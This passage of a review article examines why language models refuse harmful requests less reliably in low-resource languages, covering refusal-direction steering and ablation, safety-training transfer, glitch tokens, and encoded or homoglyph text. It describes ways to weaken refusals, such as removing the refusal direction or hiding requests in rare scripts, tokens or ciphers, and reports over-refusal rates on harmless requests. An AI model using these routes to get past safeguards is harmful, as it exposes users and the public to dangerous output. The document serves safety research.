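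None of these accuracy results can substitute for a safety result. In Nawal's small models, comprehension and the harmful share of answers after a fetch both fell. The commercial models kept most of their comprehension but refused less often.

### A comparison that includes both fertility and data

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) controlled for both fertility and the amount of data while studying a safety-related property of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. For each language, they computed the direction in the model's activations that separates its normal behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when playing a character. This direction is relevant to safety because some attacks work by assigning the model a harmful role, but it is not the refusal direction.

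Cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. It rose with a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web (rank correlation 0.77). Noise could explain part of this range, because the model played its roles less convincingly in low-resource languages and so produced fewer usable responses. But the directions from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89, so noise cannot account for most of Swahili's distance from English.

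Yoo and colleagues report that the relationship with web share remained after they controlled for fertility, so small tokens do not fully explain the effect of data. Swahili, for example, has the least English-like direction even though it uses Latin letters, which tokenizers usually split less finely than the scripts of Southeast Asia. The control does not show whether fertility still predicts the similarity among languages with equal shares of the web.

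Neither web share nor token count explains the result for Chinese. Chinese has one of the largest web shares in the sample, and Qwen3's tokenizer needs only 1.03 times as many tokens for it as for English. Yet its similarity to the English direction was 0.62, the lowest of any high-resource language. Yoo and colleagues suspect that training content is responsible, because Qwen models learn to avoid politically sensitive subjects in Chinese and this may have changed what the model treats as normal assistant behaviour.

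## Safety training and steering with the tokenizer left unchanged

Shah and colleagues claim that an inefficient tokenizer permanently limits safety, and experiments can test this. If they are right, no amount of training or steering with the same tokenizer should bring refusals of harmful requests close to the English level in a language whose text is split into many small tokens. A fair test must also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything will refuse every harmful request.

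### One refusal direction in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 languages and gave them to three chat models. They translated the answers back into English and used the WildGuard classifier to label each one as refusal or compliance. An answer that misreads the request counts as compliance, as it does in *Minionese*, which used the same classifier.

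| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
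| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The rates for German, Italian and Spanish were between 1.0% and 13.5%.

These rates do not follow token counts closely. Llama 3's tokenizer has a higher premium for Arabic (1.73) than for Chinese (1.31), yet Llama complied with fewer of the Arabic requests. The letters-only rule in Llama's tokenizer tends to break up Thai and leaves Korean intact, but Llama complied with almost three times as many Korean requests as Thai ones. Training data is a simpler explanation. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 officially supports Thai but not Korean, so Meta's safety training probably covered Thai better. Yoruba, which has by far the highest rates, uses Latin letters, though its tone marks and dotted letters may add tokens.

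Wang and colleagues then computed a refusal direction from English requests and tested removing and adding it while the models answered in other languages. Removing it raised compliance in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in almost every case. Adding the English direction lowered compliance, which in Gemma fell to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

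With the direction added, Gemma refused about half of the Yoruba requests it had previously answered. It received the same tokens both times, so its tokenizer did not prevent these refusals. But the result doesn't show that Gemma could refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, because steering adds the direction to both. In English, a similar intervention by Wolf and colleagues made a model refuse 55% of harmless requests.

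Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests inside the models. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tighter clusters that are farther apart. English had the highest score in all three models, but among the other languages the score predicts refusals poorly. In Llama, Yoruba scored 0.317 and German 0.218, yet the model complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba requests and 3.5% of the German ones.

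### Three languages written in Cyrillic

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that test. Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using the larger Qwen2.5-14B and the same classifier. The resource classes in the table come from a scale on which 5 marks the languages with the most data and tools.

| Language | Script | Resource class | Compliance rate | Silhouette score |
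|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Compliance follows the resource class in these results, though five languages are a small sample. Script alone cannot explain the differences, since the three languages written in Cyrillic range from 24.7% to 92.0% and Yoruba, written in Latin letters, falls between those two figures.

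Token count is harder to rule out, because Ivanova does not report it. Every Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, including the extra letters of Bashkir and Tajik, so a byte-level tokenizer uses at most two tokens per letter in Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik. Belarusian probably needs the fewest tokens, because it shares many word fragments with Russian. But its closeness to Russian also lets the model apply what it learned from Russian text, possibly including Russian safety examples. The comparison therefore rules out script as the main cause but does not separate the effect of token count from that of training data.

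Tajik could provide a better test because it is largely mutually intelligible with Farsi, which uses the Arabic script. Rewriting the Tajik requests in that script would give the model tokens it was trained on in Farsi while keeping the language almost the same. If refusals then rose sharply, the problem would be the written form rather than the language. No one appears to have tried this.

Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Removing the direction raised compliance to 98% in Bashkir and 99% in Tajik, so even the few refusals in these languages seem to depend on the same mechanism as refusals in English.

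Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests did not work, even in their own languages. Removing the Bashkir direction should have raised Bashkir compliance but lowered it to 72%. Ivanova concludes that a refusal direction transfers only from languages in which the model already refuses fairly well. A shortage of usable examples may also contribute. Before computing a direction, the original procedure discards harmful requests that the model seems likely to answer, and at a compliance rate of 92% few Tajik requests would remain.

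Steering at a different layer might reduce the remaining compliance of about 40%. The English direction came from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. Some of the answers counted as compliance may also be harmless. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24%, but the attack success rate was only 16%. Translation errors could add to the number of such answers, especially in Bashkir, where Ivanova was least able to check the machine translations.

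### Amharic beside three languages in Latin script

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared Amharic, which uses the Ethiopic script, with Hausa, Swahili and Twi, which use Latin letters. For each language they subtracted the average activations for harmless text from those for harmful requests. They then measured how much of the English refusal direction this difference contained:

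retained share = (English direction · other language's difference) / (English direction · English direction) × 100

A share of 100% means harmful requests in a language move the model as far along the English direction as English ones do, and a negative share means they move it the other way. The table gives the results for direct translations of the requests.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
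|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

The results for Amharic suggest that small tokens are not the main obstacle. If they were, Amharic should retain far less than the other languages, since GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, splits it far more finely than Hausa. Amharic does have the lowest average share, at −2.2%, but Hausa's is also close to zero, at −0.4%. In Mistral, Amharic retains more than Hausa or Swahili.

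The near-zero shares seem to contradict the similar directions Wang and colleagues found across languages, but the choice of harmless text could explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language, whereas Oppong and colleagues took theirs from separate sources, such as an English collection of safety prompts, a corpus of Twi translations and general instructions in Amharic. Their differences between harmful and harmless text therefore reflect topic and style as well as harmfulness, in a different way for each language. This could lower the retained share even where models recognize harm well.

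Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to produce one of several standard refusal phrases. They averaged the log-probability over the tokens of the best-scoring phrase to make languages with different token counts comparable. Amharic scored highest, at −1.28, and Twi lowest, at −2.51. But this average can favour text split into many small tokens. Once a model has produced the first byte of a character, the remaining bytes are often easy to predict, and they raise the average without making the phrase more likely. By total probability, Amharic was lowest at 0.18%, just below Swahili (0.22%) and Twi (0.23%) and far below Hausa (3.57%). These figures cover only the listed phrases, so they do not mean that the models complied with all the other requests.

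Native speakers reported corrupted script mainly in the Amharic answers. Mistral wrote strings that were not Amharic words, and Qwen2.5 sometimes answered in Chinese. Oppong and colleagues partly blame tokenization and name it as a possible confounder in their internal measurements. This is plausible because a model that builds words from many fragments has more chances to make an error. However, such errors are more likely to make an answer useless than harmful.

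### English safety data with one shared tokenizer

Yoon and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether English safety training reaches other languages. They trained two versions of the Qwen3-8B base model on the same 60,000 instructions in six languages. They also trained one version on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary instructions. Both then answered harmless requests on sensitive-sounding subjects, and a language model judged which answer was more helpful.

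| Language | Version without safety data preferred |
|---|---|
| English | 57.9% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% |
| Chinese | 41.5% |
| Arabic | 41.4% |
| Thai | 39.5% |

The safety data reduced helpfulness most in English. Yoon and colleagues interpret the smaller reductions in other languages as a sign that requests in those languages did not trigger the safety behaviour. The result for Chinese resembled the one for Arabic rather than English, even though Qwen3's tokenizer needs hardly more tokens for Chinese than for English and splits Arabic more finely. This suggests that token count does not determine how well safety training transfers.

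In the released Qwen3-32B, Chinese was 1.8 points below English, while Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai were 10 to 13 points below. Yoon and colleagues attribute the smaller Chinese gap to intensive Chinese alignment training by Alibaba. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the models differ in size and the researchers had to create the unsafe version of Qwen3-32B by removing its refusal direction. Both measure lost helpfulness instead of refusals of harmful requests. Still, the results for Chinese differed greatly between two models from the same family, and safety data is the most likely reason.

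### Training shared safety pathways

The obvious remedy is to add safety data in other languages. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Bridges Safety?* while changing less than 1% of a model's parameters. They identified neurons that contribute strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to activate together on harmful requests, or if changing one altered the other. They call a set of these links a safety pathway.

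Part of the English pathway also appears in the pathways of other languages. When Miao and colleagues disabled this shared part in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful requests that drew an answer GPT-4o judged unsafe (the attack success rate) rose from 31.4% to 52.7% on one benchmark. Disabling the same number of random links hardly changed the rate.

For the repair, they trained the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, in English and in translation, and updated only the parameters of the English pathway. They froze the embeddings, which convert each token into the numbers the model processes. The model received the same tokens with the same embeddings as before, so any improvement had to come from later processing. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests.

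| Language | Gemma-2-9B before | Gemma-2-9B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5% | 1.3% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 9.5% | 1.6% | 20.3% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 14.6% | 1.6% | 52.4% | 2.0% |
| Swahili | 14.6% | 2.9% | 37.8% | 5.7% |
| Bengali | 20.3% | 4.1% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

Bengali comes closest here to testing the permanent limit, because the letters-only rule in Llama's tokenizer tends to split Bengali words at vowel signs. Bengali's rate in Llama fell by more than three quarters, to below the original English rate, but remained the highest of the five languages. Bengali also had the highest rate in Gemma and on a second benchmark. The earlier method *MPO* (2025), which trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in its dominant one, also left Llama with its highest rate in Bengali, at 12.4%.

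This pattern is consistent with a small tokenizer effect but does not establish one. Bengali also started with a higher rate than Swahili in both models. The measurements are noisy too. Another table in the same paper gives the untrained Gemma model's Bengali rate as 13.0%, not 20.3%. A five-point gap between Bengali and Swahili is smaller than that discrepancy.

Safety training also lowered the rate in languages that Miao and colleagues left out of it. They trained Gemma five times, omitting one language each time, and the average rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali and from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

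Training on English data alone was less reliable than training on multilingual data. It lowered Gemma's average on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, while multilingual data lowered it to 2.3%. Qwen3-8B's average was 23.4% with English data and 8.3% with multilingual data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* removes the models' refusal direction before training, which gives a cleaner starting point for testing transfer among 12 European languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* summarizes the result as uneven transfer from English-only training.

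The side effects were small by most measures. Llama's score on multilingual arithmetic went from 40.7% to 40.9%. Refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. In Llama, the choice of pathway mattered less than the data. Training the safety pathway lowered Llama's average from 31.9% to 5.0%, while training the same number of random links lowered it to 9.0%. In Qwen3, training random links had almost no effect.

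Training on translated answers may make a model less fluent, which these tests would not measure. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained one Norwegian model on machine-translated answers and another on its own answers, which a judge model scored. Native speakers preferred the fluency of the second model in 67.5% of comparisons.

### Consistency between translations

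In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a term to ordinary single-language safety training. The term pushes the model's vector representations of a prompt and its translations towards collinearity (lying along the same line). If the model refuses a harmful request in English, it should then refuse its translations too. The method uses no translated answers. Wolf and colleagues applied the same idea to retokenized prompts.

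The method needs translated prompts but no answers in low-resource languages, so it avoids the effects of averaging, clipping and length limits on finely split answers in those languages. Bu and colleagues report that it improves multilingual safety across several model architectures and training methods, with limited impact on general usefulness. They also report better generalization across languages.

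### Sixty languages and the price of repair

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports the broadest test. It introduces matched harmful and harmless requests built from the same templates, so the test can measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of similar harmless ones. The training data covers 44 languages and the main test covers 60. The table shows four chat models before and after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. A language model judged the answers, and GSM8K measures arithmetic.

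| Model | Unsafe compliance | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Both Apertus models complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer of the matched harmless ones. Llama complied with far fewer harmful requests, and its refusals of harmless ones changed little. Olmo also complied with fewer harmful requests, but partly because it refused more requests of both kinds. The refusal rates for harmless requests may be too high for all four models, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. On OR-Bench, a separate set of mostly harmless prompts, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, so its repair was less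 selective than the table suggests.

If all 60 languages count equally, an average harmful-answer rate of 2.0% means that at most six of them can have a rate of 20% or more. Llama's tokenizer splits many scripts finely, so this average is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training cannot bring down a high rate in any finely split language. There could still be a limit in the most extreme cases. Some low rates could also come from misunderstanding, since a model that misreads a request rarely gives a harmful answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* also reports that gains in languages absent from training were close to those in the training languages.

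The 7 to 16 point loss in arithmetic is large compared with the effect of pathway training. The paper suggests that the general instruction data mixed into the training may be part of the cause, which would make the loss avoidable.

Yoon and colleagues compared released models with versions that had their refusal direction removed. For Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in the other five languages than in English. In most of the models, helpfulness fell more in Chinese than in English, even where the gain in safety was nearly the same. Fine splitting is unlikely to explain the larger loss in Chinese.

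## Surveys of undertrained and glitch tokens

The training studies show that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests in a language whose text its tokenizer splits into many small tokens. Undertrained tokens pose nearly the opposite problem, because they are often long, covering whole words or phrases, but appeared rarely or never in the training text. Many are also glitch tokens, which cause abnormal output. For example, a model asked to repeat one may write an unrelated word. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that became a single token in OpenAI's early GPT models. If a model can't interpret a token, it might also fail to detect the harm in a request that contains it.

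### How tokens end up undertrained

Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a smaller body of text than the model's training data, and the two can differ in content. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) tested two dozen open models, some of which share a tokenizer but were trained on different text.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed undertrained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 |
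| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 178 |

The GPT-NeoX tokenizer and model were trained on the same text collection. OLMo uses almost the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has 18 times as many undertrained tokens as GPT-NeoX.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves unused tokens in the vocabulary because it keeps every intermediate step towards a longer token. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a step towards the username "TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer rarely produces the shorter one. A single document can also add tokens if it repeats a string often enough. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German entries in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a code model, to one file of word-game solutions.

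### Detection

A token's input embedding is the list of numbers that represents it when the model reads it. Training updates this embedding only when the token occurs in the text, except that weight decay shrinks it slightly at every step. The input embedding of an unseen token therefore tends towards zero, so an unusually small embedding is a sign of undertraining.

Some models use the same numbers as output embeddings, which determine how probable each token is as the next one. Every training step changes these, because the model has to lower the probability of every wrong token. Tokens that are never the right answer all move in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and compute

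distance = 1 − cosine similarity(token's embedding, average unused embedding)

A small distance makes a token suspect. "Fishing for Magikarp" then tests the most suspect 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that lead the model to repeat the token, and confirms a token as undertrained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. In a run of this test on nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, the most suspect 2% contained 92% of the tokens that failed.

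Embedding size can mislead when the training settings are unknown. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) argues from the embeddings of an open OpenAI model that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that many factors affect embedding size, and that the article's reasoning about weight decay fails if the model shares its input and output embeddings.

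Other detectors use different signals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, found that glitch tokens cluster together among the embeddings. Their tool searches those clusters with a precision of up to 99.44%, but its average recall is 63.20%, so on average it misses more than a third of glitch tokens. *GlitchProber* (2024) classifies tokens from the model's internal activations and reports an average F1 score of 0.86. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about the next token, and report better accuracy than earlier methods on ten models.

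### Why the counts differ

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary as undertrained. Li and colleagues tested 182,517 tokens from three vocabularies on seven models and found 7,895 glitch tokens, or 4.3%. They counted a token as a glitch if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the same three tasks on ten more recent models and found glitch-token rates of 11.9% to 19.5%.

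Most of the difference comes from the definition. These results are for two versions of Llama 3 with the same vocabulary of 128,256 tokens:

| Model | Test | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Probability below 1% when repeating, most suspect 2% only | 556 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat or spell | 16,579 | 12.9% |
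| Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat, spell or give length | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The broader counts include many tokens that are not undertrained. Li and colleagues list "doesn", from "doesn't", as a glitch token for the chat model Vicuna. Vicuna's glitch tokens make up 6.68% of all tokens in Alpaca, a common instruction-tuning dataset, which means many of them are not rare. A few of GPT-4's "glitches" are refusals to repeat offensive words.

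Glitch tokens depend on the model as well as the vocabulary. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 share only a third of their glitch tokens, although they have the same tokenizer and training text. Llama 3.1's glitch-token rate falls from 17.2% in the 8-billion-parameter version to 12.4% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Tang and colleagues argue that failures on the length task don't just reflect a general inability to count characters, because models pass it for most of the vocabulary. Excluding the length task lowers the number of glitch tokens by 15% to 29%. They also cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem has not disappeared from leading models.

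### Tokens that hold part of a character

Some tokens in byte-level vocabularies contain only part of a character's bytes. Land and Bartolo left these tokens out of their counts because their prompts work only with text that can be displayed. The omission mainly affects non-Latin scripts.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, counted 1,222 to 2,956 incomplete tokens in each of five vocabularies, about 1% of the entries. To rule out undertraining as a cause of failures, they used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary. They joined pairs of incomplete tokens into short phrases that mix two scripts, then asked the model in four different ways to repeat each phrase. They counted a phrase as a failure if the model got it wrong all four times. They then repeated the test on the same phrases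 split at character boundaries.

| Model | Incomplete tokens | Comparable complete tokens | Same phrases, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The split in the last column, which the tokenizer never produces, reduced failures in four of the five models. Jang and colleagues suggest that a model relies heavily on neighbouring tokens to interpret an incomplete token, since the same bytes can belong to many unrelated characters. They think the model fails when those neighbours are unfamiliar. Ordinary Burmese or Khmer text rarely causes this problem because its fragments appear in sequences the model saw throughout pretraining. The failure rates therefore don't apply to such text.

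Developers can prevent most incomplete tokens by forbidding merges that cross character boundaries, but the single-byte tokens remain. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level vocabulary smaller than the full Unicode character set either cannot represent some text or can produce invalid text. Leaving bytes out is worse for uncommon scripts. Meister found that three tokenizers trained only on English lacked some byte values, because the training program included only the bytes that appeared in its sample. Such a tokenizer cannot represent characters that need the missing bytes.

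### Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

The vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o has about 1,660 Chinese tokens with more than two characters. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of experts classified 773 of them (46.6%) as undesirable or useless phrases. Of these, 459 advertise gambling and 219 are sexual. OpenAI used the same vocabulary for GPT-5.

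Zhang and colleagues asked models to repeat and explain the spam phrases and ordinary Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo has an older vocabulary that doesn't include the spam phrases, so its tokenizer splits them into shorter tokens.

| Model | Repeats ordinary tokens | Repeats spam phrases | Explains ordinary tokens | Explains spam phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
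| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |

Even GPT-4 Turbo has somewhat more trouble explaining the phrases, but the much larger drops in the newer models suggest that storing each phrase as one token does harm. Zhang and colleagues think the phrases were common in pretraining and absent from later training. In a public web collection, they found a Chinese news page that repeated one gambling phrase 67 times, mostly above and below the article. A model trained on such pages would learn which spam phrases occur together, which could explain why GPT models often respond to one spam phrase with another. Zhang and colleagues could not check this directly because OpenAI's training data is private.

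Such pollution is avoidable in Chinese script. By the same classification, only 1.00% of long Chinese tokens are polluted in Qwen's vocabulary and 0.17% in DeepSeek V3's. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), drawing on a report by the journalist Zeyi Yang, reports that GPT-4o does not have the problem in Hindi and Bengali because its training text in those languages came mainly from cleaner sources such as news articles.

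### The scripts most affected

None of these surveys gives undertraining rates by script, so the evidence is mostly examples. Land and Bartolo list rare Chinese characters and unused Korean syllables in Qwen, meaningless Cyrillic strings in Llama 3, a Hindi shopping phrase in Gemma, and fragments of Japanese names in a model that Rakuten adapted for Japanese. In the four models Li and colleagues tested with Llama's tokenizer, 37% to 46% of glitch tokens contain a character outside basic Latin text, compared with 6% to 13% in three OpenAI models. These figures don't show which scripts are most affected without the overall share of tokens with these characters in each vocabulary.

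Undertrained tokens and high fertility tend to affect different scripts. A script can have long undertrained tokens only if it has enough entries in the vocabulary, as Chinese does in GPT-4o's. N'Ko has almost no entries of its own, so the tokenizer encodes its text as bytes, most of which also occur in other scripts. A language's token premium is therefore a poor predictor of how many undertrained tokens it has. Incomplete tokens are the main exception, since they affect every script whose characters take several bytes.

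### Coverage of the vocabulary by safety data

Safety training leaves a further gap, because a token that is common in pretraining may never occur in the safety data. Suppose a developer has 20,000 safety examples of 100 tokens each, or two million tokens, and a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, about the same as the 201,088 listed in the model card for OpenAI's open *gpt-oss* models. Each entry would occur ten times on average, but actual counts are very uneven.

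If a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), the most common token occurs about 156,000 times in the safety text and about 41,000 tokens never occur. This assumes that the safety text covers languages in the same proportions as the text used to build the vocabulary. If all the safety text is in English, a token for a Khmer word never occurs, however many examples there are.

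A token that never appears in the safety training data can still trigger a refusal. Safety training leaves the token's input embedding almost unchanged, but it also updates the layers that process every token, and these can respond to a Khmer word if the model represents it much like its English equivalent. Miao and colleagues improved refusals through training that kept all embeddings frozen.

This route requires the model to have learned the token's meaning in pretraining. Even that may not be enough, since training on harmless retokenized prompts alone did little to improve refusals in experiments by Wolf and colleagues. A token's absence from the safety data may therefore be a weakness, most likely when the model also learned the token poorly in pretraining.

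### Repairs

The simplest repair is to delete the merge that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer produces its parts instead. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. It repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, so the total number of glitch tokens rose. The tokenizer needs many of these merges to form longer tokens. Without the merge for "rastructure", for example, it can no longer form "Infrastructure" as one token.

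*GlitchPatch*, from October 2026, uses retokenization to repair glitch tokens without changing the tokenizer or the model. For each glitch token, a program looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text. It ranks them by how reliably the model handles their parts, tests up to eight in full prompts, and stores the best one if it also passes a separate set of tests. When a request contains a listed glitch token, the service substitutes the stored sequence after tokenization.

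The method repaired an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens across ten models. It doesn't change normal tokens, and the lookup adds less than 0.1% to response time on average. But 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens have no usable substitute, mainly because they are single bytes or other short units. Developers must rebuild the list whenever they fine-tune the model. A service that re-encodes incoming text has to make the substitutions afterwards, or re-encoding will restore the glitch tokens.

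Earlier repair methods change how the model processes glitch tokens. *GlitchProber* corrects activations and reports repairing 50.06% of glitch tokens. GlitchEdit, by Tang's group, blends a glitch token's embedding with those of similar normal tokens. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds a small trained component that switches on only for certain inputs, and reports a repair rate of 86.88%. *GlitchPatch* outperformed all three in the comparison by Tang and colleagues.

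Preventing undertrained tokens before a model is trained is easier than fixing them afterward. Land and Bartolo recommend building the vocabulary from text that represents the training data, preparing both in the same way, and checking for undertrained tokens after a small trial run. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that developers should include tokenization in their security testing, and notes that they seldom identify undertrained tokens.

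### Refusals before and after repair

Two studies tested how safely models respond to harmful requests that contain glitch tokens. One of them, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reports that GlitchEdit lowered the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 96.36% to 2.87%. It also reports that glitch tokens caused unsafe output across models with different tokenizers and got past moderation systems. A string that is one undertrained token in one vocabulary may be several ordinary tokens in another, so undertraining alone is unlikely to explain effects that carry over between tokenizers. Another possible explanation is that unusual text itself weakens refusals.

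*GlitchPatch* tests the tokens' effect more closely. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, put a randomly chosen glitch token in each request, and had another model judge the answers. The table gives average repair rates over all ten models and average unsafe-output rates over those three.

| Repair | Glitch tokens repaired | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23.4% |
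| *GlitchProber* | 24.6% | 21.2% |
| *GlitchCleaner* | 70.7% | 15.6% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 8.8% |
| *GlitchPatch* | 85.1% | 6.1% |

*GlitchPatch* changes only the tokens, not the text of the requests, so the fall from 23.4% to 6.1% is good evidence that glitch tokens can weaken refusals. Retokenization in general does not explain the fall, since Wolf and colleagues found that unfamiliar token sequences make models refuse less. However, Tang and colleagues did not test the same requests without glitch tokens, so it is unclear how many unsafe outputs the tokens caused in total.

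Restoring a model's ability to read a glitch token does not fully restore its refusals. *GlitchCleaner* repaired more tokens than GlitchEdit but left almost twice as many unsafe outputs. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly.

Neither study provides evidence about differences between languages. *GlitchPatch* does not break down its results by language, and a randomly chosen glitch token will seldom be the word that makes a request harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could read the Chinese spam phrases but did not measure refusals. It is still mostly conjecture that undertrained tokens, or gaps in the safety data's coverage of the vocabulary, weaken refusals in particular languages or scripts. A direct test would use harmful requests in several languages, each with an undertrained token that carries the harmful meaning, and compare refusals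 before and after replacing that token with well-trained ones.

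## Tests with encoded text and unusual characters

Encoding can make a whole request hard to read, much as a glitch token does with a single word. The sender rewrites the request in a cipher, in a standard encoding such as Base64 (which represents any data as plain letters, digits and a few symbols), or in rare Unicode characters that resemble ordinary letters. Each token may be common, but the sequence is unlikely to appear in safety training data. Researchers therefore use encoded requests to test how far refusals extend beyond ordinary text.

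### Why models can read text that tokenizers split badly

Tokenizers have long tokens for common strings, and encoding replaces those strings with rare ones. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character English text into 128 tokens, but into 294 after a simple letter-substitution cipher that keeps the number of characters the same.

Homoglyphs, which *Data interference* (2025) describes as characters that look alike but have different Unicode codes, break up individual words. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) point out in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that changing one character makes the tokenizer re-split the surrounding word. This disturbs the token sequence far more than deleting the whole word would.

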